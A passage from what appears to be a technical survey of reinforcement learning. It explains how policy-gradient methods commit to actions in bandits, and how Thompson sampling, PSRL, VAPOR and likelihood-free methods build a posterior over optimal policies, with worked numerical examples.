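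The probability 0.61 is thus the value an optimization procedure has reached so far. It depends on the starting point, the learning rate and the path the updates took, and it would match a degree of belief only by coincidence.

### How early luck can decide the outcome

A partly optimized policy may still become optimal, depending on how fast it stops trying alternatives. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* for bandits where every arm gives a fixed positive reward, so the only randomness comes from the agent's choice of arms.

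They compared the softmax rule above with two faster methods. The *natural policy gradient* corrects for the way the parameters represent the policy. If the agent knew the exact gradient, this method would add $\eta\,r(a)$ to each arm's parameter, and its shortfall from the best arm would shrink exponentially, whereas the softmax rule's would shrink only in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ updates. The other method, a normalized gradient that takes steps of constant length, is also exponentially fast.

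In practice the agent sees the reward of only one arm at a time. The natural gradient then adds $\eta\,r(a)/\pi(a)$ to the parameter of the arm the agent pulled and nothing to the others. Dividing by $\pi(a)$ compensates for pulling some arms rarely, so the update is still correct on average. Suppose the agent chooses between the safe arm, which pays 0.6, and a sealed arm that always pays 1, with a learning rate of 1 and equal starting probabilities. If it pulls the safe arm first, that arm's probability rises to 0.77. It reaches 0.88 after a second consecutive safe pull and 0.98 after a fifth. Over an infinite run, the probability that the agent never opens the sealed arm is about 0.29. In that case, it becomes almost certain to choose the safe arm without learning anything about the better one.

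The softmax rule reaches only 0.86 after the same five pulls, because the factor $1 - \pi(a)$ damps each further step. Mei and colleagues capture the contrast with the *committal rate*. Imagine that an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ happens to sample action $a$ forever, and ask how quickly the probability of everything else disappears:

$$\kappa(\mathcal{A}, a) = \sup\Big\{\alpha \ge 0 : \limsup_{t\to\infty}\; t^{\alpha}\,[1 - \pi_t(a)] < \infty\Big\}.$$

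If the remaining probability falls like $1/t^2$, the committal rate is 2, and if it falls exponentially, the rate is infinite. The softmax rule has a committal rate of 1, and both faster methods have an infinite one. The dividing line is 1 because the chance of never choosing anything else is the product of all the $\pi_t(a)$, which stays above zero exactly when the remaining probabilities have a finite sum, as they do for $1/t^2$ but not for $1/t$. Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm can be sure of reaching the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 on every inferior action. This condition isn't sufficient, since a policy that never updates has a rate of 0 and learns nothing.

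Mei and colleagues also prove a trade-off for algorithms that can tell good actions from bad only through their own samples and that commit to both equally fast. Such an algorithm either reaches the best action with probability 1, at a rate no better than $1/t$, or converges faster but sometimes settles on a worse action. TRPO and PPO, two popular algorithms, build on the natural gradient, and Mei and colleagues offer the trade-off as an explanation for why the same code can give very different results with different random seeds. They suggest training several copies and keeping the best. In the example above, the probability that five independent copies all ignore the sealed arm is about 0.002.

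Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved that the softmax rule also reaches the best arm when rewards are noisy, if the learning rate is constant and small. *Small steps no more* (2025) proved that it does so with any constant learning rate, provided no two arms have the same mean. The algorithm cannot sample only one arm forever, because the damping stops that arm's probability from approaching 1 too quickly. The 2023 paper calls this "weak exploration", since it uses neither a bonus nor a posterior.

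But "eventually" can mean a very long time. Baudry and colleagues looked at regret, the total reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. For two arms, they found a learning-rate threshold at the gap $\Delta$ between the mean rewards. With a learning rate a little below $\Delta$, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of pulls. With a learning rate above $\Delta$, regret on some bandits grows like a power of the number of pulls. They simulated two arms that each give a reward of 1 or −1 at random, with averages of 0.1 and 0, and ran each setting 10,000 times. The table gives the share of runs that lost more reward than choosing at random would lose on average.

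| Learning rate | After 5,000 pulls | After 10,000 pulls | After 20,000 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the gap | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| The gap | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Twice the gap | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Five times the gap | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

The values in every row fall over time, as the convergence theorem requires, but those in the last row fall slowly. So a safe learning rate depends on the gap, which an agent in an unknown environment does not know. Baudry and colleagues show that, with two arms, an agent that knows only the number of pulls $T$ can keep its regret to the order of $\sqrt{T \log T}$ by using a learning rate of $\sqrt{\log T / T}$.

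More arms make the problem worse. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a continuous-time approximation with two nearly equal good arms and a number of much worse ones. While the policy is dropping the bad arms, the parameters of both good arms rise, and random noise puts one ahead. By the time the bad arms are gone, one good arm has almost all the probability, and it may well be the slightly worse one unless the learning rate is as small as the square of the gap between the two. The construction needs more than a few arms, and Lattimore doubts that three would be enough. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) proves a matching guarantee for small learning rates in discrete time. In continuous time, *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) again finds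 convergence at every fixed learning rate but logarithmic regret only at small ones.

### What a baseline changes

Practitioners usually subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward and multiply the scores by $r - b$. This changes individual updates but not the expected update, because the action probabilities always add up to 1 and the scores therefore average to zero. With a baseline of 0.5 and a learning rate of 1, a reward of 0 from the sealed arm now lowers its probability from 0.5 to 0.38. The same happens for a reward of 0 from the coin arm, so the baseline lets a reward of 0 change the policy but doesn't distinguish the two arms.

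Textbooks use a baseline to reduce the variance of the updates. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows that the baseline also affects which policy the agent learns. A low baseline makes the agent commit to whatever it has tried, while a high one makes it less likely to repeat its last action. With the natural gradient, the minimum-variance baseline can still lead the policy to converge to a worse arm, while some larger baselines guarantee convergence to the best one. But Mei, Dai and colleagues point out that if $b$ exceeds the best arm's reward, every pull makes the pulled arm less likely, and the policy never settles on an arm.

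*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) examines the usual baseline, the policy's own expected reward. In the example with a sealed arm that pays 1, this baseline is $0.6p + (1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the safe arm, so a safe pull scores $-0.4(1-p)$ relative to it. Each one now pushes the safe arm's parameter down, so the policy can recover from an early run of safe pulls. With this baseline and a suitably controlled learning rate, the natural gradient always reaches the best arm eventually, even though the variance of its updates remains unbounded.

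The proof uses the true expected reward as its baseline, which includes the payoff of an arm the agent may never have tried, and the paper leaves estimated baselines as an open question. Convergence can again be slow. In one simulation with 20 arms and very noisy rewards, the policy started with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best arm, whose mean was 0.95 against 0.97 for the best. It stayed near that arm for about eight million updates before moving to the best one. Throughout that time, the high probability came from the starting policy, and nothing the agent had observed justified it.

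### Randomness kept on purpose

Designers often stop the probabilities from reaching 0 or 1 by adding a reward for randomness. The entropy of a policy in state $s$ is $\mathcal{H} = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is zero for a deterministic choice and largest for an even spread. Entropy regularization maximizes

$$J_\alpha(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

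where the coefficient $\alpha$, also called the temperature, sets what randomness is worth. In a bandit the best policy under this objective is the Boltzmann rule with the true mean rewards, $\pi(a) \propto e^{r(a)/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an agent choosing between the safe arm and the coin arm pulls the coin arm 27% of the time. It does so after a million pulls as well as after ten, and it would do so if someone had told it both averages in advance. The 27% follows from the gap of 0.1 and the coefficient of 0.1. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.01 reduces it to less than 0.01%, and a designer who lowers $\alpha$ during training will see the randomness disappear on the designer's schedule, whatever the agent has learned.

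*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) is the best-known algorithm of this kind. It trains two kinds of neural network, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how good they are, using stored experience that earlier versions of the policy collected. The critic counts future entropy along with future reward, so the agent aims for states in which it will be able to act randomly later, as *A Max-Min Entropy Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single button worth 1, and another to a room with ten buttons worth 0.9 each. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the second room is worth $0.9 + 0.1\ln 10 \approx 1.13$, and the agent chooses its door 79% of the time, although nothing about the rooms is unknown. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) presents a later version that can adjust the temperature automatically to hold the entropy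 near a target, which the designer still has to choose.

This randomness is useful when part of the state is hidden, when the environment may suddenly change, and when a task has several good solutions that one stochastic policy can keep available (*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). An agent that still tries the safe arm now and then will notice if that arm's reward changes to 2. Entropy also helps keep the policy from committing to one arm too early, because no arm's probability can shrink to zero while $\alpha$ stays fixed.

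The entropy term does not direct exploration, though. It rewards a pull of the coin arm as much as an equally likely pull of the sealed arm, so the agent spends effort on outcomes that teach it nothing. In a problem like the branching maze, fresh randomness at each step also makes exploration harder.

### Policies with memory

All of this concerns a policy that sees only the current state. There is a strong defense of policy gradients if the policy has a memory and is trained on many environments instead of one. Researchers call this *meta-learning*, or learning to learn.

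Suppose each training episode in the three-arm example lasts ten pulls and begins with a new sealed arm, which is full or empty with equal probability. The policy now has the form $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history of pulls and rewards in the current episode. The derivation above still holds, except that the expectation also averages over the draw of the environment. Without memory, the policy can't do better than the safe arm's 6, because a sealed arm that is redrawn every episode is then equivalent to a coin flip. With memory, the best policy opens the sealed arm first, keeps pulling it if it is full, and otherwise switches to the safe arm, for an average of 7.7 per pull. This is the Bayes-optimal plan, because the objective is now the same average over environments as in the Bayes-adaptive MDP.

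The posterior comes from the frequencies of the training episodes, and training never computes it. Suppose the agent opens the noisier sealed arm first in 1,000 episodes, and that arm gives a reward with probability 0.9 or 0.1. About 500 of these episodes have the good arm, which gives a reward in about 450 of them. The other 500 have the bad arm, which gives a reward in about 50. Among the roughly 500 episodes that begin with a reward, about 90% have the good arm, which matches the posterior from Bayes' rule. The gradient for the agent's action after a first reward is an average over only these episodes.

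Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, develop this argument in general and prove it most simply for prediction. Draw a hypothesis from a prior, generate a sequence from it, and train a predictor with memory on the logarithmic loss, which penalizes it for giving low probability to what happens next. The predictor with the smallest expected loss is the Bayesian mixture

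$$\pi^*(\tau) = \sum_M P(M)\,P(\tau \mid M),$$

and its forecast of each next symbol is the average over hypotheses, weighted by their posterior given the sequence so far. The trained system has to carry in its memory whatever the posterior depends on, such as the number of heads and tails so far. The result describes the minimum of the loss. It does not guarantee that a particular network can represent that minimum or that training will find it.

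In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, chosen because their exact Bayesian solutions can be computed. For the bandits, they used a policy-gradient algorithm and episodes of 20 pulls to train recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. Over 500 episodes and ten training runs, the networks' rewards were virtually indistinguishable from those of the optimal strategy, which is based on Gittins indices. In an illustration, networks trained on 20 pulls also coped with 30.

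They then compared the agents' internal states by training another network to translate one agent's states into the other's and checking whether the translated states gave the right outputs. The trained networks' states translated well into the Bayesian agent's, but the reverse was less reliable. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than they need. For example, the Bayesian agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, while the network may not be. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that translated well, probably because a large random network keeps a trace of every input. Similar states are therefore weak evidence on their own, and the matching behaviour is stronger.

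Even a perfectly trained agent of this kind does not express its beliefs through its action probabilities. In the three-arm problem, it opens the sealed arm first with probability 1, although it assigns probability one half to the arm being full. The agent stores this belief in its memory, and its action probabilities follow from the plan it bases on that belief. Ortega and colleagues describe how a different training setup can produce agents that use Thompson sampling instead. Those agents would first choose between the safe and the sealed arm with equal probability.

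Training the weights is still ordinary policy-gradient optimization, with the usual risks. If the policy chooses between the safe and sealed arms at random, regardless of past results, opening the sealed arm first lowers the expected total by 0.1, so the first updates discourage it. The sealed arm becomes the better first choice only once the policy uses the result to choose the right arm on a little over 52% of the remaining pulls, assuming it otherwise keeps choosing at random. A policy that stops choosing the sealed arm too early may stay with the safe arm for a long time. *Meta-Learning Bandit Policies by Gradient Ascent* (2020) reduces this risk by starting from a bandit strategy with proven guarantees and using the gradient to improve its average reward over a distribution of problems.

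The distribution of training environments also acts as the agent's prior, so errors in that distribution carry over to the agent. If only one sealed arm in ten is full during training, the trained agent never opens one, and neither does the exact planner that starts from a probability of 0.1. Further episodes will not correct this, because the agent's weights are fixed after training.

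## Deriving a posterior over optimal policies from beliefs about the environment

A distribution over policies that measures ignorance has to start from the agent's beliefs about its environment. Each environment the agent considers possible has a best policy. The probability that a given policy is the best one is therefore the total probability of the environments in which it is best:

$$P(\pi^* = \pi \mid D) = \sum_M P(M \mid D)\,\mathbf{1}[\pi = \pi^*_M], \qquad \pi^*_M = \arg\max_{\pi'} J_M(\pi').$$

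$\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise, and $J_M$ is the expected return in environment $M$. The result is the posterior over optimal policies.

In the slippery corridor, suppose the agent has pressed "down" once and moved down. It now gives normal wiring a probability of 0.9, so "always down" is the best policy with probability 0.9 and "always up" with probability 0.1. The slips affect these probabilities only by making the evidence about the wiring less conclusive, because a policy's value $J_M$ already averages over them. Once the agent is sure of the wiring, it gives one policy a probability of 1, although that policy still fails in one episode out of 82.

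The biased coin from O'Donoghue's example behaves the same way. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 when the coin lands heads, and the other is the safe arm, which gives 0.6. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the probability that the coin is the better arm is about 0.70. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, it exceeds 0.9999, even though the next flip is about as hard to predict as before.

The order of the two averages matters. Suppose the agent simulates one payment from each of the three arms and pulls the arm with the highest, breaking ties at random. It pulls the coin arm with probability 3/8, which rises to 1/2 once it has found the sealed arm empty and stays there forever. The posterior over optimal policies gives the coin arm zero probability from the start because it is based on average payoffs.

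### Thompson sampling

Listing the whole distribution is rarely practical. Ten states with four actions each already allow about a million deterministic policies. But an agent can draw from the distribution without listing it, by drawing an environment and solving that. William Thompson proposed the idea for bandits in 1933 and Malcolm Strens applied it to MDPs in 2000, according to Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*. Their version, PSRL, repeats four steps:

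1. Draw one environment at random from the current posterior.
2. Compute the best policy for that environment, as if it were the true one.
3. Follow this policy until the episode ends.
4. Update the posterior with the states and rewards observed.

When there are finitely many states and the prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice, the agent can update its beliefs about transitions by counting. It tallies how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and adds one to the matching entry after every transition.

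If each pull of the three arms is an episode, PSRL is Thompson sampling, the agent described earlier that guesses whether the sealed arm pays and acts on its guess. It guesses again at every pull until it has opened the arm. Over ten pulls it earns 7.5 on average, compared with 7.7 for the Bayes-optimal plan and 8 for an agent that knows in advance whether the sealed arm pays. In a long run, Thompson sampling earns an average of 0.5 less in total than that agent, and the Bayes-optimal plan earns 0.3 less.

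The difference arises because Thompson sampling ignores how many pulls remain. With a single pull left, it still pulls the sealed arm half the time and averages 0.55 instead of 0.6. It also follows only policies that are best in at least one possible environment. So in the earlier game with two switches, it presses one and loses 0.5 on average, although an agent that plays only once should press neither. Osband and colleagues state that their algorithm is not Bayes-optimal and does not approximate the Bayes-optimal solution.

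PSRL saves computation because each episode requires solving only one known MDP, as Osband and Van Roy (2016) point out in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*. They compare it with optimism, the rule of acting as if the most favourable plausible environment were real. Optimism does better on the three arms, because it opens the sealed arm at once, but it can do worse when there are many states. In one of their examples, every episode leads from a starting state to one of $2N$ others, each equally likely and each with a fixed reward of 0 or 1. An optimistic algorithm that sets a plausible range for each state separately assumes the top of every range at once, so its estimate becomes far too high as $N$ grows. A randomly drawn environment overestimates some states and underestimates others, so the errors partly cancel. In simulations with 1,000 episodes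 of data, the optimistic algorithm's estimates were badly off, while those of PSRL stayed stable.

### How much reward it can lose

The usual measure of performance is the Bayesian regret, which is the regret averaged over environments drawn from the agent's prior:

$$\mathrm{BR}(K) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_{M^*}(\pi^*) - J_{M^*}(\pi_k)\big)\Big],$$

where $M^*$ is the true environment, $\pi^*$ its best policy and $\pi_k$ the policy in episode $k$. The agent can't compute this, because it doesn't know $\pi^*$. Osband and colleagues get around the problem with one observation. If the prior is right, then given the data so far, the true environment and the drawn environment $M_k$ have the same distribution. The best return in one therefore equals, on average, the best return in the other, and the expected loss in episode $k$ is

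$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_{M_k}(\pi_k) - J_{M^*}(\pi_k)\big].$$

This is the return predicted for the agent's policy in the drawn environment, minus the return the policy actually gets. On the first pull of the three arms, the predicted return is 1 or 0.6, an average of 0.8, and the agent actually gets 0.55, so the expected loss is 0.25. If the predicted return was too high, the agent has just followed the policy whose results reveal the error.

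Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, turn this argument into the sharpest bound so far. For $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{BR}(K) \le C\sqrt{S A H^3 K\,\ell} + C\,S^2 A H^2\,\ell,$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\ell$ collects factors that grow only logarithmically. Once $K$ is large, four times as many episodes at most about double the total loss, so the loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Apart from the logarithms, no algorithm can guarantee a slower growth for every prior. The bound of Osband and colleagues grew in proportion to $S$ instead of $\sqrt{S}$, and sharper results before 2026 needed special assumptions about the prior. Goo and Hong's bound holds for any prior, including one in which learning about one state changes the agent's beliefs about another.

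The second term can dominate until $K$ is very large. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, it is the larger term for the first 80 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem also assumes that the agent exactly computes its posterior and solves each sampled environment. Because Bayesian regret is an average over the prior, the algorithm can still learn slowly in individual environments, as noted in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026). Modified algorithms that add some optimism to the sampling also have worst-case guarantees.

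### The chain

PSRL follows the policy it samples for a whole episode. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) shows why with a chain of $L$ squares. The agent starts at the left end. On every square but the last, it can go right for a tiny negative reward, or leave the chain for zero reward and lose the chance to reach the last square in that episode. The last square gives a fixed reward, which the agent initially believes is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The agent learns which it is by reaching that square once.

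There are only two candidate policies. The agent should go right on every square if the reward at the end is 1, and leave on every square if it is −1. So for each square considered separately, the probability that "right" is the best action is one half.

If the agent acts on those separate probabilities, it in effect tosses a new coin on every square. It needs $L-1$ results of "right" in a row to reach the end, which takes $2^{L-1}$ episodes on average, or 524,288 with 20 squares. Drawing a new environment at every step has the same effect, since the agent learns nothing on the way.

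| How the agent chooses | Right on the first square | Right on later squares | Average episodes to reach the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each square's own probability | half the time | half the time | $2^{L-1}$ |
| Thompson sampling, one draw per episode | half the time | always, if it went right at first | 2 |
| Probability given optimal actions so far | half the time | always | 2 |
| Bayes-optimal plan | always | always | 1 |

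The separate probabilities are correct, but they don't capture how the squares depend on each other. The true posterior divides its probability between two policies, whereas an independent coin toss for each square spreads it evenly over 524,288. Just under half of these policies go right for a while and then leave, which isn't optimal in either environment.

### State-action optimality

Tarbouriech and colleagues restore the connection by asking a different question about each square: would the best policy come here, and if so, what would it do? For each step $l$, they define the event $\Gamma_l(s)$ that the agent is in state $s$ after taking only optimal actions, and the event $\Gamma_l(s,a)$ that, in addition, $a$ is the optimal action there. If the agent knows the transition probabilities and is unsure only about rewards, it can act on these events with

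$$\pi_l(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\Gamma_l(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} P(\Gamma_l(s,a'))}.$$

On the second square of the chain, "right" has probability one half, because the best policy reaches that square and goes right if the reward at the end is 1. "Leave" has probability zero, because the policy that leaves does so on the first square. The ratio of the probability of "right" to the total is therefore 1, so an agent that has started going right continues to the end.

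That certainty comes from acting consistently with the assumption that brought the agent to the second square, and is not a belief about the reward. The agent has seen nothing new there, so it still gives the good ending a probability of one half.

The probabilities of the events $\Gamma$ partly reflect randomness in the environment. Suppose the agent knows the corridor's wiring is normal. Under its best policy, it presses "down" on the middle square but slips to the top square one time in ten. So at step two, the event "on the top square, with 'down' as the best action" has a probability of 0.1, although the agent has nothing left to learn. Dividing by the total probability for the top square, which is also 0.1, removes this randomness and gives "down" a probability of 1.

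Thompson sampling draws from the same distribution. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that the visit probabilities of its random policies average to exactly the probabilities of $\Gamma$. Estimating the distribution this way requires averaging many draws, though, and computing it exactly is infeasible for most problems.

### VAPOR

Their approximation, VAPOR, replaces the draws with a single optimization. Its inputs are, for every step, state and action, the expected reward $\bar r$ and a number $\sigma$ for how unsure the agent is about that expected reward, together with the expected transition probabilities. It searches over tables $\lambda$ that assign each state and action a probability of being visited, subject to the condition that the visits fit the transitions. The objective is

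$$\max_\lambda \sum_{l,s,a} \lambda_l(s,a)\Big[\bar r_l(s,a) + \sigma_l(s,a)\sqrt{-2\ln \lambda_l(s,a)}\Big].$$

The output is the best table $\lambda$, which approximates the probabilities of $\Gamma$, and the agent chooses actions in proportion to its entries.

The square root comes from a limit on how much learning that an event occurred can raise the expected reward. If an action is part of the best policy, its reward is probably higher than the agent thought. The size of the increase depends on how unsure the agent was ($\sigma$) and how surprising it is that the action is part of the best policy (a smaller $\lambda$ means more surprising). The maximum of the objective is therefore at least the return the agent could expect if it knew its environment.

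In the three-arm example, $\sigma$ is 0 for the safe arm and the coin arm, whose averages the agent knows, and 0.5 for the sealed arm. With $p$ for the probability of the sealed arm, the objective is

$$0.6\,(1-p) + p\,\big(0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{-2\ln p}\big),$$

and it peaks at $p \approx 0.54$, close to the exact posterior's 0.5. The coin arm gets nothing, since it has a lower average than the safe arm and no uncertainty to make up for it. The maximum is about 0.85, somewhat above the true 0.8. After one look into the sealed arm, every $\sigma$ is zero and VAPOR simply picks the better arm.

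Randomness in the rewards affects $\sigma$ only by slowing learning. For rewards with noise of size $\nu$, Tarbouriech and colleagues bound $\sigma$ after $n$ visits by $\sqrt{(\nu^2+1)/n}$. An agent that did not know its coin was fair would therefore start with a bonus for the coin arm, and the bonus would shrink toward zero as the agent saw more tosses. If the transitions are also unknown, VAPOR plans with their averages and increases $\sigma$ to compensate.

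Assuming independent priors for the rewards and independent Dirichlet priors for the transitions, Tarbouriech and colleagues prove a regret bound for VAPOR that is a factor of $\sqrt{L}$ above the best possible, where $L$ is the number of steps in an episode. They also compare VAPOR's table with the average of 1,000 Thompson-sampling draws on 10-by-10 grids with random rewards, and the two maps of visited squares look much alike. On the chain, they list VAPOR as going right from the first episode, so it is more optimistic there than the distribution it approximates. The later comparison on the exploration problem DeepSea tests whether that optimism helps.

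### When only a simulator is available

Everything so far needs Bayes' rule, and Bayes' rule needs the likelihood, the probability that each possible environment gives to the data. A simulator of an epidemic or a machine may produce realistic histories and offer no formula for their probability. Masini, Viscardi and Baccini (2026), in *Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS*, approximate the posterior over optimal policies in this situation by comparing simulated histories with the real one. The simplest version of the idea, rejection sampling, draws environments from the prior, simulates a history in each, and keeps those whose history comes close enough to the real one. LF-IBIS refines this as the data arrive:

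1. Draw many candidate environments from the prior (50,000 in the main test) and simulate 50 short histories in each.
2. When a new real observation arrives, extend every simulated history by one interaction. Give more weight to candidates whose histories still resemble the real one.
3. Draw a new set of candidates in proportion to the weights, then shift each slightly at random, accepting or refusing the shift by a rule that favours the better match.
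4. When there is no new observation, lower the tolerance, which is the distance at which a simulated history counts as close, and repeat the weighting and redrawing.
5. Solve each remaining candidate for its optimal policy. The collection of solutions is a sample from the approximate posterior over optimal policies.

Masini and colleagues tested the method on a simulated clinical trial in which an agent assigns 48 patients, one after another, to treatment or control. The true remission rates were 0.8 with treatment and 0.3 without. Treatment also had a 70% chance of causing a side effect that reduced the reward by 0.2. With uniform priors on the two remission rates, the exact posterior has a simple formula, so they could measure how far each approximation was from it. The table gives the energy distance between the approximate and exact posteriors over the policy, averaged over ten runs on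 the same 48 patients. This distance is zero when the two distributions are identical. LF-IBIS has two figures, one for each of two ways of lowering the tolerance.

| What the algorithm compares | LF-IBIS | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| How often each treatment led to each outcome | 0.034 and 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Only the total reward | 0.068 and 0.027 | 0.220 |

With detailed data, plain rejection was more accurate than LF-IBIS and took 13 seconds, against 23 to 29 minutes. With only the total reward, rejection needed 150 million simulations to find 725 acceptable ones and was much less accurate than LF-IBIS. The more elaborate method is therefore worth using when the available summary of the data is crude, which is likely for a complicated simulator. In the second test, however, Masini and colleagues chose the tolerance by comparing the resulting approximations with the exact posterior,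 which would not be available in a real application.

In the first test, the LF-IBIS posteriors were slightly narrower than the exact ones. Masini and colleagues attribute this to processing the patients one at a time. But Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether the data arrive one at a time or all at once, so the extra narrowness must be an approximation error.

Their "optimal policy" is also a different object from the one defined above. They solve each candidate environment with entropy regularization, the reward for random action choice, at a temperature of 1. With the true rates, treatment is worth 0.66 per patient after side effects and the control 0.3. The regularized optimal policy therefore treats a patient with probability

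$$\frac{e^{0.66}}{e^{0.66} + e^{0.3}} \approx 0.59.$$

With the entropy term, an agent that knew both rates exactly would still send 41% of patients to the worse option. Without it, the optimal policy in each candidate environment is either to treat everyone or to treat no one, and the posterior over optimal policies is just the probability that each is optimal.

The result thus contains two kinds of randomness. The sampled policies differ because the agent does not know the remission rates, and this spread disappears as patients accumulate. Each sampled policy is also random because of the temperature, and that randomness remains. Whatever the agent learns, the policy stays between 0.24 and 0.70, its values at the most extreme possible rates. The agent's confidence in the treatment is instead given by the share of sampled policies above one half. Masini and colleagues fix the temperature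 at 1 because rescaling the rewards has the same effect as changing the temperature. That is true, but fixing the temperature makes the policy depend on the units of reward. If every reward were ten times as large, the same rates would give 0.97 instead of 0.59.

### Cost and approximate beliefs

For large problems, the agent cannot compute the exact posterior over environments or exactly solve the environment it samples. VAPOR's optimization problem also grows with the number of states, actions and steps. Agents with neural networks therefore use approximate beliefs, and errors in those beliefs carry over to the policies.

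*Model-based Policy Optimization under Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Chen and Murphy, 2024) gives a small example with two environments, which have probabilities of two thirds and one third and different best policies. Suppose approximate inference wrongly puts all the probability on the less likely environment. An agent that samples an environment from these beliefs and follows the best policy for it will always follow the policy for the less likely environment, and never learn that the other was more likely. The policies would have the correct probabilities if the agent kept some randomness in its choice of policy even after sampling an environment.

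In practice, several policies are trained for each learned model on a mixture of simulated and real experience, because the real experience limits the damage from a wrong model. On a pole swing-up task with rare rewards, regret was lowest when around 40 to 50% of the data was real and highest when none was. The remaining spread of policies then also reflects distrust of the agent's own calculation.

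### Wrong priors

Thompson sampling chooses each policy with the probability that the agent assigns to its being best, so it takes a long time to try a good policy with a tiny prior probability. Suppose the sealed arm is full, but the agent's prior probability of this is 0.1. Thompson sampling opens the arm on the tenth pull on average, after losing 3.6 in reward. The exact planner with the same prior and ten pulls never opens it, so here Thompson sampling recovers from a mistaken prior better than the optimal method does, despite being cruder.

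An agent recovers from a poor prior more slowly when each result provides little evidence. In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) studied two arms and two candidate environments, with $p$ as the prior probability of the true one. They show that when $p$ is small, the regret over $T$ pulls can reach the order of $\sqrt{T/p}$, and that it cannot exceed this order under a mild condition on the rewards. Lowering $p$ from 0.5 to 0.01 makes $\sqrt{T/p}$ about seven times as large. In their hard case, one arm pays 1 half the time, and the other pays 1 slightly more often in one environment and slightly less often in the other. With $p = 0.01$ and 10,000 pulls, the arms' probabilities of paying differ by about 0.035. The agent rarely tries the better arm because $p$ is small, and it learns little when it does because the difference is small.

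This is consistent with Goo and Hong, whose bound holds for any prior as long as the true environment is drawn from it. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) covers the case where the environment is drawn from a different prior. Over $H$ pulls, the extra loss from using the wrong prior is at most $2H^2 B$ times the total variation distance between the two priors, where $B$ is the largest possible gap between arms. For a distance of 0.01 and a gap of 1, the bound is 2 over ten pulls. Over 100 pulls it is 200, which is more than the largest possible loss of 100.

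Some wrong priors do cause a constant expected loss on every pull. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) describes an example in which safe arms return a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and good risky arms do so with probability 3/4. The agent's prior assigns each risky arm only a $1/T^2$ probability of being good. With $T = 1{,}000$ pulls, the chance that the agent ever tries a given risky arm is about one in a thousand. If a risky arm is good, the agent therefore loses an average of 0.25 reward per pull in almost every run.

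The agent's set of models may also not include the true environment. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies how Thompson sampling then behaves with two arms. The agent may settle on one arm. In a "self-confirming" case, each arm produces data that favour the model under which that arm is best, so early luck decides where the agent ends up. In a "self-defeating" case, each arm's data favour the other model, so the agent's beliefs never settle. A posterior that keeps moving can therefore be a sign that the set of models is wrong, which more data will not fix.

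### Ties

The construction refers to *the* best policy, but an environment may have several. If two arms both yield exactly 0.6 and the agent knows it, the posterior over the best arm depends on how ties are broken. Always choosing the first arm puts all the probability on it, while tossing a coin splits the probability evenly, which looks like complete ignorance even though the agent has nothing to learn. Goo and Hong fix a tie-breaking rule in advance, and Wang and colleagues assume a single optimal policy. The choice of rule doesn't affect the regret, because tied policies perform equally well, but it does affect what the probabilities mean.

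Ties are common because a policy also specifies actions for states it never reaches. In the chain, if the last square pays −1, every policy that leaves on the first square earns the same, whatever it would do on later squares. With 20 squares, there are 262,144 such policies. Tarbouriech and colleagues require an optimal policy to act optimally on every square, including those it never visits, which is why "leave" has probability one half on the later squares. If the tie-breaking rule chose "right" there, even the agent with separate probabilities would reach the end in 2 episodes on average. The tie-breaking rule does not affect state-action optimality in this example, because state-action optimality counts only the squares that the best policy visits.

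## Inference over trajectories, and how it counts luck as good choice

The posterior over optimal policies is based on data and beliefs about the environment. A popular branch of reinforcement learning, called "control as inference" or "RL as inference", uses the word "posterior" for something else. Researchers assume that an episode went well and use Bayes' rule to infer which actions probably led to that outcome. The standard account is Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018).

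### Labels for good steps

In Levine's construction, every step of an episode carries an extra variable, $O_t$, which is 1 if the step counts as "optimal" and 0 otherwise. The probability of a 1 grows exponentially with the reward:

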